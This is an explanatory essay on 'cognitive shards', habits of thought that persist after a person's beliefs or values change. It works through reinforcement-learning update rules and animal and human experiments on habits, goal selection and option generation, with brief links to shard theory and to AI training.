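# Cognitive shards: habits of thought that outlast the values and concepts behind them

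## What is a cognitive shard?

A cognitive shard is a learned habit of thought, triggered by a cue, that can persist after the beliefs or values that supported it have changed. Suppose a woman spent ten years in a political movement that explained every conflict by who dominates whom. She has since left, thinks the movement was wrong about society, and believes disputes should be decided on their merits. Yet when two colleagues argue over a missed deadline, she starts asking herself which of them holds the power before she has heard what happened.

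Her change of mind may be sincere, but one step in her thinking has lagged behind it. She took that step so often, and with so much approval from her friends, that it now happens automatically whenever she encounters a quarrel. The same lag could occur in an AI system, since engineers also train those by rewarding some outputs over others. Psychologists have studied this lag in outward behavior for decades, mostly in rats that press levers, and much of the vocabulary comes from their research.

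### Planning a route and taking the usual turn

A person who moved across town last week can easily plan a route home from work, but she may turn towards her old house if she is chatting to a passenger or listening to the radio. Drummond and Niv use this slip in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* to illustrate two ways of choosing that, according to them, the brain uses in parallel.

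Planning the new route takes a *world model*, which is what an agent has learned about how things are and what leads to what. Here that means the street map and the new address. It also takes a *reward model*, a learned estimate of how good outcomes are, which gives a high score to arriving at her own door and zero to arriving at a stranger's. (Engineers who train language models use "reward model" more narrowly, for a separate network that scores the model's answers.) Drummond and Niv include both in a single world model. Separating them helps with cases like the political one, because a person can discover that a movement had its facts wrong and keep its ideals, or the reverse. *Model-based* choice works out the consequences of each option with the world model and values them with the reward model. A driver who chooses this way can replan as soon as she hears that a road is closed. But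 planning takes effort and time, and when a problem has many branches, the search can become too long to finish.

*Model-free* choice means taking the action with the highest *cached value*, without working out its consequences. A cached value is a stored score for an action in a situation, and it changes only through direct updates. These updates come from *reinforcement*, the strengthening of whatever led up to a good outcome. Each time the old left turn brought her home, its cached value rose a little. The *cue* is the part of the situation that triggers the response, in her case the look of the junction at the end of a working day.

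Knowing about the move does not correct the score because the score is a single number that sums up everything that used to follow the action, both immediately and later. A score of 8 for "turn left here" does not include the reason "because I live down there", so it stays at 8 when the address changes. In the algorithm that Drummond and Niv describe, the agent acts, compares the result with what the score predicted, and raises or lowers the score according to the difference. She therefore has to make the turn and get a worse result than predicted before the score falls. Drummond and Niv stress that this does not make habits irrational, since habits take little computation and formed because they kept leading to good results.

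The driver's habit could also be a mental one. At five o'clock, still at her desk, she starts working out whether the bridge will be jammed, even though she no longer crosses it. For years, this was worth working out at that hour. The cue is the clock, and the response is a mental operation. If the same learning rule applies to mental operations, then the news of the move has not changed this one's score.

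### Where the two words come from

Adam Morris's *Habits of thought* (2022), a Harvard doctoral dissertation, argues that the rule does apply, at least sometimes. Morris starts with people who take their usual route to work though they know it is closed for construction, or reach for their morning coffee while trying to quit caffeine. He observes that existing models of habit cover physical actions, such as pulling levers and picking buttons, but not mental ones, such as repeatedly fantasizing about coffee or planning how to get the next cup. A habit of thought, in this sense, is a mental operation that someone repeats because it was rewarded or used often in the past. His experiments found this pattern in setting goals and calling options to mind, but not in choosing ready-made sequences of button presses.

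Morris also proposes that such habits make planning manageable by narrowing what the planner has to consider. In the former activist's case, habit determines the question before she starts deliberating. She can then reason very carefully about it from her new beliefs, even though she learned to ask it only under her old ones.

The word "shard" comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in September 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. They hold that human values are influences on decisions, formed by reinforcement and activated in certain contexts, according to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was a postdoc. For example, when a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates. Credit assignment, which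 identifies what led to the reward, then strengthens the thoughts responsible, such as the decision to spend time with the friend. This creates an influence on the person's later choices in similar company. The definition in LessWrong's *Shard Theory*, a wiki entry on a closely related forum, applies to both brains and artificial neural networks.

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022), an overview from the same summer, describes the mechanism more explicitly. When a baby gets a lollipop onto his tongue, the sugar activates reward circuits that his genes built. These circuits cannot reliably pick out which of the brain's recent computations led to the reward. Udell suggests that they may follow a rule as crude as reinforcing everything that ran in the last thirty seconds and was not running just before. Such a rule would reinforce the baby's thinking as readily as his reaching, which is necessary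 for a habit of thought to form. In Udell's account, the simplest shards run a rote sequence when a certain input triggers them, while large ones can be clever enough to bargain with each other. He acknowledged that the theory would probably fail, and he listed things it could not explain, such as why people get better over a lifetime at learning from their mistakes.

The phrase "cognitive shard" has no settled definition in either literature. As used here, it keeps shard theory's idea of a reinforced computation activated by a cue, but drops one of the theory's main claims, that shards *are* the person's values (Pope and Turner). A cognitive shard is an operation that continues without the value it once served. The concept is an extrapolation, because Morris's evidence comes from laboratory tasks and shard theory is, so far, mostly argument. Neither shows that ten years in a political movement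 leaves a cognitive shard.

### Beliefs, values, biases and traits

A belief is a commitment about how things are. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) repeats an old description of beliefs as the "map by which we steer", and a map can be accurate or inaccurate. The question "Which of them holds the power?" directs attention, and as a question it can't be accurate or inaccurate. Shards are still easy to confuse with beliefs that rarely change. According to the same paper, psychologists' "core beliefs" resist change even in people who recognise that there is evidence against them. But those people still hold the belief and would presumably say so if pressed, whereas the former activist would deny that she still holds hers.

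A shard is harder to distinguish from a value. On the simplest view, a value is whatever the agent's reward model rates as good, and a person will usually defend it when asked. Aronowitz (2025), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that this view is incomplete for humans and other animals, because part of what they value lies in how they divide up the possibilities in the first place. On that view, a woman who sorts every quarrel into the powerful and the powerless still values something of her old creed, whatever she says about it. Part of this disagreement is over the word "value", since both descriptions predict that she will keep sorting quarrels this way. But they may predict different reactions when a friend points it out. If the sorting expresses a value, she should want to defend it or feel some loss in giving it up, whereas if it is only a habit, she should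 be mildly embarrassed and glad to be rid of it.

A cognitive shard comes from a person's own history, whereas many of the familiar biases appear in people regardless of what they used to believe. Psychologists also use "bias" to mean systematic error, and a shard need not lead to error. In a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, for example, it may well be right to ask first who holds the power.

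A shard also differs from a character trait. A suspicious person is suspicious in many settings, whereas a shard depends on its cue. Drummond and Niv illustrate how habits in general depend on cues with a person who walks home on autopilot and still turns left at the correct intersection. Similarly, the former activist may think of power in every quarrel but never when she is choosing a dentist.

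### The criterion, and the experiment behind it

An agent has a cognitive shard if it can state a new belief or value and endorses it, but still follows the old habit of thought when a cue triggers it. A language model may not endorse anything in the human sense, so the nearest substitute for endorsement is that it reliably gives the new answer when asked directly and also applies it in other tasks.

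The criterion comes from the devaluation test, a laboratory procedure for animals, which can't state or endorse anything. The test arose from an old dispute about what a rat learns when it learns to press a lever for food. Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response but isn't itself part of what the animal learns. Edward Tolman held that animals learn which action brings which outcome. If an experimenter makes the food worthless to the rat, Tolman's theory predicts that the rat will stop pressing the lever, while Thorndike's predicts that it will continue.

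Adams and Dickinson reported the classic version from Cambridge in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the procedure. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, until the rats ate fewer of them. A comparison group had both the pellets and the illness, but never together. Finally, the rats returned to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced pellets. If pellets had arrived, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now brought something unpleasant, and the experimenters could not have told old learning from new.

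The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others. They were using what they knew about the outcome, as Tolman would have predicted, so the founding experiment found no habit. Pressing persisted when experimenters trained the animals for longer. Drummond and Niv contrast a short course of training, such as four daily sessions, with an extensive one of fifteen, after which rats go on pressing for food that has made them sick. Killcross and Coutureau's *Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) describes the same progression, in which responding is goal-directed at first and becomes habitual after overtraining on one routine.

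But a rat that keeps pressing does not always have a habit. Balleine and colleagues trained sixteen thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever (half did the reverse), and rewarded the sequence with sucrose solution in a single session. Eight rats fell ill straight afterwards and the other eight only six hours later, too late to put them off the sucrose. The next day, the rats that had fallen ill straight away performed the second action much less than the delayed group did, but the first action just as often. This suggests that the first action had become a habit and the second had not, which is how Drummond and Niv read a very similar experiment. But in a follow-up, Balleine and colleagues let some rats taste the sucrose again before the test, and those rats cut back on the first action too. A cached value for that action should not have changed, since the rats had only been drinking.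 More likely, the rats that had not tasted it again had not yet found out that they disliked sucrose, at least not in the way that governs the first action.

A person can also announce that she has left a creed before the change has sunk in. If she still thinks in the old way, her conversion is unfinished and the habit is not a shard. "Endorses" therefore has to mean that the new value shows in some other part of her behaviour, not only in what she says. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* reports the equivalent in rats: after devaluation, they pressed the lever as much as before but went to the food tray less often. The new value was affecting their behaviour even though the old response continued. (Amphetamine had sped up habit formation in these rats, so they don't show how quickly a habit normally forms.) For the former activist, the matching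 evidence would be that she still starts by asking who has power, but then sides with whichever colleague has the better case.

Long practice doesn't guarantee a habit either. The rats in *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* had pressed a lever for alcohol over at least a hundred sessions, yet they still pressed less after free access to alcohol. Dickinson argued in 1985 that habits form when an animal stops experiencing any connection between how much it responds and how much reward it gets, rather than after a certain amount of training. In his account, this tends to happen late in training, once performance has become steady. If the same is true of thought, which is a guess from research on rats, people could easily acquire a shard in a movement whose members applaud every mention of power, whether or not it helps to settle anything.

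Dickinson concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on the training behind it. The former activist's question about her two colleagues could be either, and nobody could tell which from hearing it once. An observer would have to follow her through several quarrels in which, by her own current account, power makes no difference to who is right, and record whether she asks it anyway.

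## How does a habit of judging fall behind new beliefs and values, and how does it catch up?

If the former activist's habit follows the model-free learning rule, it should fade over a number of quarrels that anyone can calculate. The calculation is easiest for the move that used to follow her question about power: once she had decided which party was stronger, she condemned that party. Some psychologists doubt that habits contain stored values at all, but the rule gives definite numbers. In its simplest form it is

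Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Here Q is the cached value of a move in one kind of situation, such as "condemn the stronger party" in a quarrel at work. The reward that follows the move is r, and r − Q is the *prediction error*, which is how much better or worse the result was than predicted. The *learning rate* α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of this error is added to Q. The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old Q. With α at 0.1, a reward of 1 raises Q from 0.5 to 0.55.

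Her beliefs do not appear in this rule, and her values appear only in r, when she registers how good or bad a result was. Model-based evaluation uses both directly:

value of a move = Σ P(o) × V(o)

P(o) is the probability that the move leads to outcome o, according to her world model. V(o) is how good that outcome is, according to her reward model, and Σ means adding up the products for all possible outcomes. Suppose that in her movement years, condemning the stronger party put the weaker one ahead nine times out of ten, and that she valued that outcome at 1 and any other at 0. The sum is 0.9, and a long run of such results would also bring the cached value to about 0.9. Later she no longer sees any merit in putting the weaker party ahead as such. V(o) drops to 0, so the sum is 0 the next time she works it out, but the cached value is still 0.9.

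### Counting the corrections

Instead of making the old move, she could look at the act itself and ask, for example, whether the colleague had promised to meet the deadline. For simplicity, suppose the cached value of this rival move stays at 0.3, and the new reward model gives the old move 0 every time. Suppose also that she acts on habit alone and always makes the move with the higher cached value.

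The first time she condemns the stronger party and registers the result as worthless, the error is 0 − 0.9. The score drops by a tenth of that, to 0.81, and the second time it drops to 0.73. Each correction removes a tenth of the remaining score, so the steps get smaller. After ten corrections the score is 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.31, and she still makes the old move. After the eleventh it is 0.28, and from then on she looks at the act first.

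Eleven quarrels might take only a month in a bad office. But the score is corrected only when she notices how good her judgement was, and judgements often have no visible result. She may think badly of the manager on the train home, and nothing comes of it. If one occasion in five brings feedback, the old move needs about 55 occasions to lose, and throughout that time she could describe her new values sincerely and accurately.

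Delayed results slow the correction further. *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* describes *Q-learning*, a standard model-free algorithm that replaces r with R + γ max Q(S′, a). R is the immediate reward, S′ is the situation that the move leads to, and max Q(S′, a) is the highest cached value of any move available there. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The score for condemning the manager therefore depends partly on another cached value, which may itself be out of date. Suppose she condemns him, joins the feud that follows, and refuses to work with his team, and the project collapses only after that. The first time this happens, only the score for refusing to work with the team falls. The score for joining the feud starts to fall the second time, and the score for condemning him starts to fall only the third time.

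With a constant learning rate, ten years of practice take hardly any longer to undo than one. A score that starts at 0 and is rewarded with 0.9 on every use reaches 0.895 after fifty uses, so the next nine years add almost nothing to it, and the old move still loses after eleven corrections. If the learning rate shrinks with experience, the extra years matter much more. *Predictive representations* (2024), a survey by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, notes that the proof that Q-learning arrives at the right scores requires rates that meet the "Robbins-Monro conditions". Roughly, the rates have to shrink, but not too fast. A simple way to do this is to make the score the average of all past rewards. If she had N uses rewarded with 0.9 and then n worthless ones, the average is 0.9 × N/(N + n), which falls below 0.3 only when n is more than twice N. A habit that took ten years to build would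 then take over twenty to lose at the same rate of use. A shrinking learning rate is sensible in a stable world, where each new result should count for little against a long record, but it makes the lag much worse when her values change.

### Storing a forecast without its value

An agent can also store part of the calculation. With the *successor representation*, it keeps a forecast of which outcomes tend to follow a situation, and looks up how good they are only when it has to choose. In symbols,

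V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

V(s) is the value of a situation s, such as having just condemned the stronger party. R(s′) is the present reward of a later situation s′. The stored weight M(s, s′) is how often the agent expects to be in s′ after s, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* credits this formula to Dayan. The formula looks like the model-based sum, but M is a precomputed forecast that doesn't contain the individual steps from s to s′, so the agent cannot change one of them.

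Suppose the former activist cares about only one outcome, that the weaker party comes out ahead, and her forecast gives it a weight of 0.8. When she values this outcome at 1, her judgement of the old move is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If she later values it at only 0.25, because the weaker party is often in the wrong, her judgement immediately drops to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2.

Suppose that she still values the outcome at 1, but reads convincing evidence that condemning the strong seldom helps the weak. The true weight is 0.2, so her judgement ought again to be 0.2. But the stored weight, and therefore her judgement, stays at 0.8. To change it, she has to see for herself, several times, that the weaker party does not come out ahead. The weight can change by the same kind of rule as a cached value, moving toward 1 when the outcome follows and toward 0 when it doesn't. With a learning rate of 0.1, her judgement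 would fall below the rival's 0.3 after about eighteen experiences on average.

| Learner | What it stores | Change of values | Change of beliefs about what leads to what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | One score for each move | Misses it until experience corrects the score | Misses it until experience corrects the score |
| Successor representation | A forecast of outcomes, and separately how good each one is | Catches it at once, for outcomes already in the forecast | Misses it until experience corrects the forecast |
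| Model-based | A world model and a reward model | Catches it | Catches it |

The restriction to "outcomes already in the forecast" matters because the forecast depends on how the agent used to behave. Carvalho and colleagues point out that an agent that chooses well encounters unrewarding situations less often, so its forecast may barely include them. If one of them suddenly becomes valuable, the agent can overlook it. Suppose the former activist now values reconciliation above everything. In her movement years she never stayed after a quarrel to see whether the parties could make up, so the stored weight for reconciliation is close to zero, and multiplying it by even a very high value gives almost nothing. She would quickly stop enjoying the defeat of the strong, but would be slow to see which of her options lead to reconciliation.

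Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, tested whether people store such forecasts. In their first experiment, 58 people each played twenty games. In each game they watched two sequences of three images, one ending in a larger reward than the other, and rated which starting image they preferred. They then saw only the middle and end of each sequence. In some games the two final rewards had swapped places, changing what the outcomes were worth. In others, the middle images now led to each other's endings, changing what led to what. In a third set of games, nothing changed. The players then rated the two starting images again, with up to twenty seconds to think.

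Both changes reversed which starting image was better. A purely model-based learner would have adjusted equally to both, while a purely model-free one would have adjusted to neither, because the starting images never appeared in the second stage. The players shifted their preferences after both changes, but more when the rewards had swapped than when the paths had (t = 2.89, p < 0.01). They also took longer to answer after the paths had changed. Momennejad and colleagues could explain these results by combining a stored forecast with some planning. In a second experiment, people chose their own way through the rooms of a castle, and they again adjusted better to new rewards than to new paths.

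The difference between the two kinds of change was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations (the test statistic divided by the square root of the number of players). The same calculation gives about 1.2 for games with changed paths compared with games with no change. So these players mostly caught up with new facts, though a stored forecast held them back a little. They had also learned the old paths only minutes before. If years of practice make people rely more on stored forecasts, a convert who has learned new facts should lag further behind than one who has adopted new values, but the experiment did not test this. *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* acknowledges that it is unclear how people come to have such forecasts.

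The successor representation also makes it harder to tell a habit from a fresh judgement. If the former activist drops her old verdict as soon as her values change, an observer might conclude that she thought the matter through. But she might only have multiplied an old forecast by a new value. If the facts change next time instead of her values, that forecast could be wrong.

### Old categories

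All these formulas assume that the agent has already sorted its situation into a kind. Q scores a move in a *kind* of situation, and a plan is worked out in terms of *kinds* of outcome. If the sorting is old, a person can have up-to-date beliefs and values and still judge in the old way.

Aronowitz's example in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She has disavowed the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings agree with her new convictions. But she still divides the week into Shabbat and the rest, counts days from sunset, and wonders at lunchtime whether to have meat or dairy. This can change what she eats, since she might choose a different meal if she asked whether she wanted something spicy. More careful planning would not help her much, because she could value every meat dish and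 every dairy dish correctly by her present tastes and still never compare them by how spicy they are.

Whether the lunchtime question expresses a surviving value, as Aronowitz holds, or is only a leftover habit, the mechanism is the same.

The former activist's old category is "a quarrel between a stronger and a weaker party". Suppose she has since adopted a new one, "a broken agreement". A missed deadline fits both. The old category has a score of 0.9 for condemning the stronger party, while the new one has no scores yet. So the old cue still triggers the old move, and she will build up scores for the new category only when she manages to use it.

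Why would a brain leave its categories out of date? Part of Aronowitz's answer is that changing them is expensive. Someone who redraws her categories each time her values shift has to keep working out which set is best, and has to translate everything she has learned into the new terms. If the new values and the new categories keep altering each other, she could also end up with a serious mistake. And some people change back, in which case the work was wasted. One can write the worth of a set of categories c as

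VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for "value of representation". U(π_c) is how well things can be expected to turn out if the agent follows the best plan it can make with those categories, and C(c) is the effort of using them. A crude set of categories that takes no effort to use can therefore have a higher VOR than a set that leads to better plans but takes effort. For example, Masha can use her question to narrow down lunch in a second, and most days the meal is fine.

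The psychological evidence for this is indirect. People divide what they see into events, keep those divisions in memory, and are sometimes slow to revise a memory when they learn something new, especially if nothing has made them recall it since. Upbringing affects where the divisions fall. In a 2018 study that Aronowitz describes, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers tended to press it when someone changed direction, which French usually marks with a new verb, and the German speakers did not. But Aronowitz found no study of whether past values survive in present categories. Masha is an imagined case, supported by general findings about memory.

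Old categories can also hide other errors. Aronowitz considers a person who asks a friend whether she talked too much in class. She might sort the possible answers into "yes" and "no", or into "yes, and I do talk too much" and "no, but she's just being nice". If she sorts them the second way, no answer can reassure her. Similarly, if the manager in the deadline quarrel admits his mistake and the former activist sorts this as "the powerful protecting their position", she counts her condemnation as a success, even though by her new values she has treated an honest man unfairly. The r in the update rule is then high, so the score for the old move goes up.

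### Catching up between quarrels

So far, the old scores have changed only when something happened to her. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed an algorithm called Dyna, in which the world model also trains the cached values between experiences. Gershman, Markman and Otto describe how it works in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (2014). The algorithm chooses each action using cached values alone. Between actions, it takes a remembered situation and move, uses its model to predict what would follow and how good that would be, and applies the ordinary update rule as though this had really happened. This process, called *replay*, lets a person who acts purely out of habit benefit from what she knows, provided she has had time to go over it.

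If ten simulated updates follow each real one in the worked example, the score for condemning the stronger party is corrected eleven times after a single quarrel. It then stands at 0.28, and the old move no longer has the highest score. Without replay, this took eleven quarrels.

That assumes all ten replays are of the old move. *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards* (Krueger and Griffiths, 2018) describes a version of Dyna that picks its replays at random from past experience. If the old move made up a tenth of what she remembered, it would get one simulated correction per quarrel on average, and would lose after about six quarrels. Brains may choose their replays better than that. Carvalho and colleagues describe a model by Mattar and Daw in which the choice of the next memory depends on *need*, which is how often the agent expects to be in that situation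 soon, and *gain*, which is how much reward it stands to win by updating the score. On this model, the week before a tense family dinner is a good time to lose a habit of judging one's relatives, because need is high. The model also reproduces a pattern that researchers have recorded in rats, whose brain cells replay a route forwards before the rat sets out and backwards after it gets a reward.

Replay helps only if the imagined results reflect her new beliefs and values. If she goes over old quarrels the way her friends in the movement used to tell them, as stories in which the strong were humbled and deserved it, then each simulated r is high. Ten replays at 0.9 in one evening would raise a score that had fallen to 0.28 back to 0.68, undoing eleven real corrections.

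Gershman and colleagues looked for signs of replay in four experiments with students at the University of Texas. Students first learned that picture A led to a green screen and picture B to a blue one. They then chose between A and B for money. A paid a little more, and they picked B only about 12 per cent of the time. In the third stage, they saw only the green and blue screens, where the best choice on green paid 2 cents and the best on blue paid 25. Finally, they chose between A and B ten more times without seeing what they earned. No student had gone from B to the 25 cents in a single run, so ordinary model-free learning could not have raised B's score. Replay could have raised it during the third stage by linking the memory that B led to the blue screen with the new knowledge of what that screen paid.

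In the first experiment, with 119 students, those who could concentrate on the third stage went on to pick B 56 per cent of the time. Others had to keep count of high-pitched tones during that stage, and they picked B only 41 per cent of the time. This fits the idea that the counting left them less capacity for replay. In the second experiment, the distracted students caught up when the third stage had fifty choices instead of thirty. That could be due to the extra time or to the extra practice, so in the third experiment everyone counted tones, and half of the students then sat quietly for three minutes listening to a piano piece by Prokofiev. They picked B 54 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for those who went straight on. Nobody had learned anything new about the money in those three minutes. (The printed test for this result has too many degrees of freedom for the 106 students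 who took part, so its exact strength is uncertain.)

The fourth experiment tested whether students instead worked out the answer by planning when they made the final choices. It moved the tone counting to the final stage, where it should have interfered with planning, but the counting made no detectable difference. In one version, with 92 students, those who counted tones picked B 48 per cent of the time and the others 46 per cent.

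Before the final choices, those 92 students had read that their earnings would not depend on the second screen, so B was the worse picture for that stage. They still picked it nearly half the time, up from at most a tenth earlier. This is quite close to a cognitive shard made in under an hour, because a preference from earlier learning persisted despite a new instruction. It also shows that replay can leave people with a score that no longer fits the task. But some students may have misread the instruction, and an average near one half could include people who were guessing.

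Gershman and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out every other explanation. Students could have been planning with a mistaken idea of how far ahead their choices counted. Distraction also made students worse at learning what the two screens paid, which might explain the first result without any replay. The second experiment is evidence against this last explanation, because distracted students given fifty choices were still worse at learning what the screens paid, yet switched to B as much as the other students.

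### What stops the correction

The former activist's score can change only if she makes the old move, in reality or in imagination, and registers that the result was poor. A person who avoids the cue never does this in real life. If she has found quarrels painful since her break with the movement and leaves the room whenever one starts, the score stays at 0.9 for as long as she keeps this up. She and her friends may think she has lost the habit, because nobody sees it. If Mattar and Daw are right about need, avoidance also reduces replay, because she no longer expects to be in a quarrel soon.

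Approval from old companions works differently because it changes r itself. Suppose her new values give the old move 0, but she still spends her evenings with friends from the movement, and each time she condemns the stronger party, someone's nod adds 0.4, making the total reward 0.4. The old move's score then falls from 0.9 towards 0.4 but no lower, so it never drops below the rival's 0.3, however many quarrels she goes through. This can happen even if she doesn't endorse her wish for approval, as long as the nod still feels good.

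Her own emotions could have the opposite effect. Krueger and Griffiths suggest that guilt and remorse are rewards and punishments that the model-based system produces to retrain habits, as when a dieter who cannot resist a piece of pie feels guilty afterwards. They write the total reward as R + F, where R comes from the world and F is the internal addition, or *pseudoreward*. They do not discuss approval from companions, but if the nod counts as an R of 0.4, an F of −0.4 would cancel it, and the old move would lose after eleven corrections, as before. If stronger remorse brought the total down to −0.6, the old move would lose after five.

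Remorse of the wrong kind could do harm. The best course of action is certain to stay the same only if the pseudoreward has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is a score for how promising a situation is, s is the situation before the move and s′ the one after it. In other words, the emotion should match how far the move has set her back or helped her on. If she felt equally bad about every thought of power, she might learn to ignore it even in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant, where it matters. Krueger and Griffiths tested their method only in computer simulations. In one of them, a learner that started 24 steps from the exit of a maze found the shortest path on its first attempt, once 24 rounds of planning had set the pseudorewards. Whether human guilt works like this is an open question.

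A sudden, complete break may also protect the old habit. According to *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, which applies learning theory to behavioural therapy for autism, some models imply that a learner can treat an abrupt change as the start of a new context, learning afresh there and leaving the earlier learning intact. Consistent with this, a response is less likely to return later if its rewards stop gradually than if they stop all at once. The former activist might move to another city, make new friends and judge quarrels there on their merits, then go back for a reunion and soon be condemning the stronger party again.

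## What experiments show that people form habits of thought?

In the arithmetic for the former activist, rewards raised or lowered a score for each of her mental moves, as they would for a rat's lever presses. Testing whether people really learn mental moves this way is harder than counting lever presses, because experimenters can't see a goal or a passing idea. They have to infer it from a later choice or ask the person about it. The best evidence so far concerns setting goals and calling options to mind.

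### Setting a goal

At any moment, a person could set herself an enormous number of goals, and she can't work out the consequences of them all. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposed that people select goals by habit and then plan how to reach them. Its example is a journalist who covers a different story every day. Getting interviews is a good goal every day, so a cached value is enough to select it. But reaching a president takes different steps from reaching a dissident, so she has to plan those steps each time. The former activist's question about power could be a habitual goal of this kind.

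To test the proposal, an experimenter has to show that reward strengthened the goal itself, and not only the action that served it. The review *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a game that separates the two. In each round, the player chooses between two of four actions, numbered 1 to 4. Actions 1 and 3 usually lead to a blue state, and 2 and 4 usually lead to a red one, so a player who picks 1 is presumably trying to get to blue. Occasionally, whichever action she picks, she lands in a green state instead, where she can also earn a reward.

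Suppose she picks 1, lands in green and wins. Green is equally likely after every action, so the win gives her no reason to prefer any of them, and a pure planner would ignore it. A habit of pressing 1 would make her press 1 again. But suppose a later round offers her 3 and not 1. She didn't press 3 before the win, and the relevant similarity between 3 and 1 is that both usually lead to blue. If the win makes her more likely to pick 3, it must have strengthened the goal of getting to blue.

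Kool reports that players showed this effect in several experiments, but doesn't give its size. The effect suggests that a reward can strengthen a goal that did nothing to bring it about. If the former activist's friends in the movement were warm and funny, pleasant evenings with them may have strengthened her habit of asking about power, even though the evenings would have been just as pleasant without it.

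The game is evidence that people store scores for goals, but because the players want the reward from start to finish, it doesn't show that these scores lag behind a change of values.

### After the rewards stop

Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, also tested people after the rewards had stopped. They showed 86 people a field of moving shapes. The shapes were mostly pink or mostly green, mostly circles or mostly crosses, and moved mostly up or mostly down. A polygon in the middle indicated whether to report the colour, the shape or the direction. For each person, one of these three rules earned a reward on 85 per cent of correct answers, and the other two on 15 per cent. After six blocks of 96 trials and a six-minute break, the participants did two more blocks, knowing they could no longer win anything.

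They were still better at the rule that used to earn rewards. Their odds of a correct answer were 1.15 times as high as on the other rules, which would take someone from 75 per cent correct to about 77.5, and they answered 1.7 per cent faster. It seems unlikely that the rewards had just trained their eyes for, say, colour, because everyone had practised all three rules on an earlier day, and during the rewarded blocks people did not improve faster on the favoured rule than on the others.

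If the favoured rule had become a habit in the full sense, it should also have interfered with the others. Each short stretch of trials used only two of the rules, so Ballard and colleagues could compare how well people applied a low-reward rule when it alternated with the favoured rule and when it alternated with a different one. They found no reliable difference. Reward had made one way of thinking slightly easier, but had not made the participants inflexible.

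This counts somewhat against cognitive shards, though perhaps less than it seems. The former activist's question comes to mind when nothing calls for it. In this task, the polygon indicated the right rule on every trial, so no rule had to come to mind unprompted.

### What comes to mind for dinner

In *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues studied what comes to mind by itself. They proposed that people use cached values to come up with a few options, then work out which is best in the present situation. They tested this in nine experiments with 3,972 people, after excluding some for reasons such as failing a comprehension check.

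In the first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and that the doctor had ruled out food that was moist, had seeds or needed a lot of chewing. They had thirty seconds to decide what to cook for themselves. Afterwards they listed every dish they had considered, including any they had rejected at once, and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and for how well it suited that night's restrictions. The two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), so the experimenters could tell their effects apart.

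People mostly thought of food they liked. They rated 66 per cent of the dishes above the midpoint for general liking and 13 per cent below it. For suitability, the figures were 49 and 33 per cent, so a third of the dishes that came to mind were poor answers to the question. In a statistical model with both ratings, liking predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. But people chose sensibly from their lists. They rated 85 per cent of the dishes they picked above the midpoint for suitability and only 3 per cent below it.

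People may not remember every option they considered, but Morris and colleagues asked them afterward because asking during the decision could have disturbed it. In a check of the method, people typically listed two to four options, and more when they had longer to think.

Liking might also have been relevant, since the participants were going to eat the food. In the second experiment, 90 people imagined cooking for a friend on crutches who had similar requirements, and were told they would not eat any of the food themselves. Their own tastes again predicted what came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did. Their tastes were still not quite irrelevant, because someone could reasonably use her own liking as a clue to what a friend would enjoy.

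In a third experiment, 105 people also rated how often they ate each dish, to test whether people think of the dishes they eat most often, regardless of how much they like them. Frequency did matter, but again only about a third as much as liking. At least for food, this favours the view that habits of thought store values over the view that they only record repetition.

Suitability did have some influence on what came to mind. Morris and colleagues suggest that people can search their memory directly for some features, such as "crispy" or "dry". If so, a convert would benefit from new values that come with features she can easily search for. In a quarrel, asking "Who promised what?" might quickly bring the relevant facts to mind, while asking "What would be fair?" might leave more room for her old ideas.

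### Points that no longer count

Experimenters can't control the long history behind people's favourite dishes, so the next experiments gave people new values to learn. Each month of the year was randomly assigned a value between 1 and 12 points. Participants chose between pairs of months 132 times, seeing both values after every choice. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. Better answers earned more money, and the best answer was May. The instructions emphasised that the old points were irrelevant to the new question.

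Months that used to be worth more still came to mind more often. In the first run (324 people), the slope that Morris and colleagues report implies that the odds of thinking of the 12-point month were about 1.4 times those of thinking of the 1-point month (p = 0.011). The ratio was about 1.3 in a preregistered repeat (373 people, one-tailed p = 0.023) and 1.4 in a third run (326 people, p = 0.043). These effects are small and only just pass the usual significance threshold, but all three are in the same direction. Once a month had come to mind, its old points had no detectable effect on whether people chose it.

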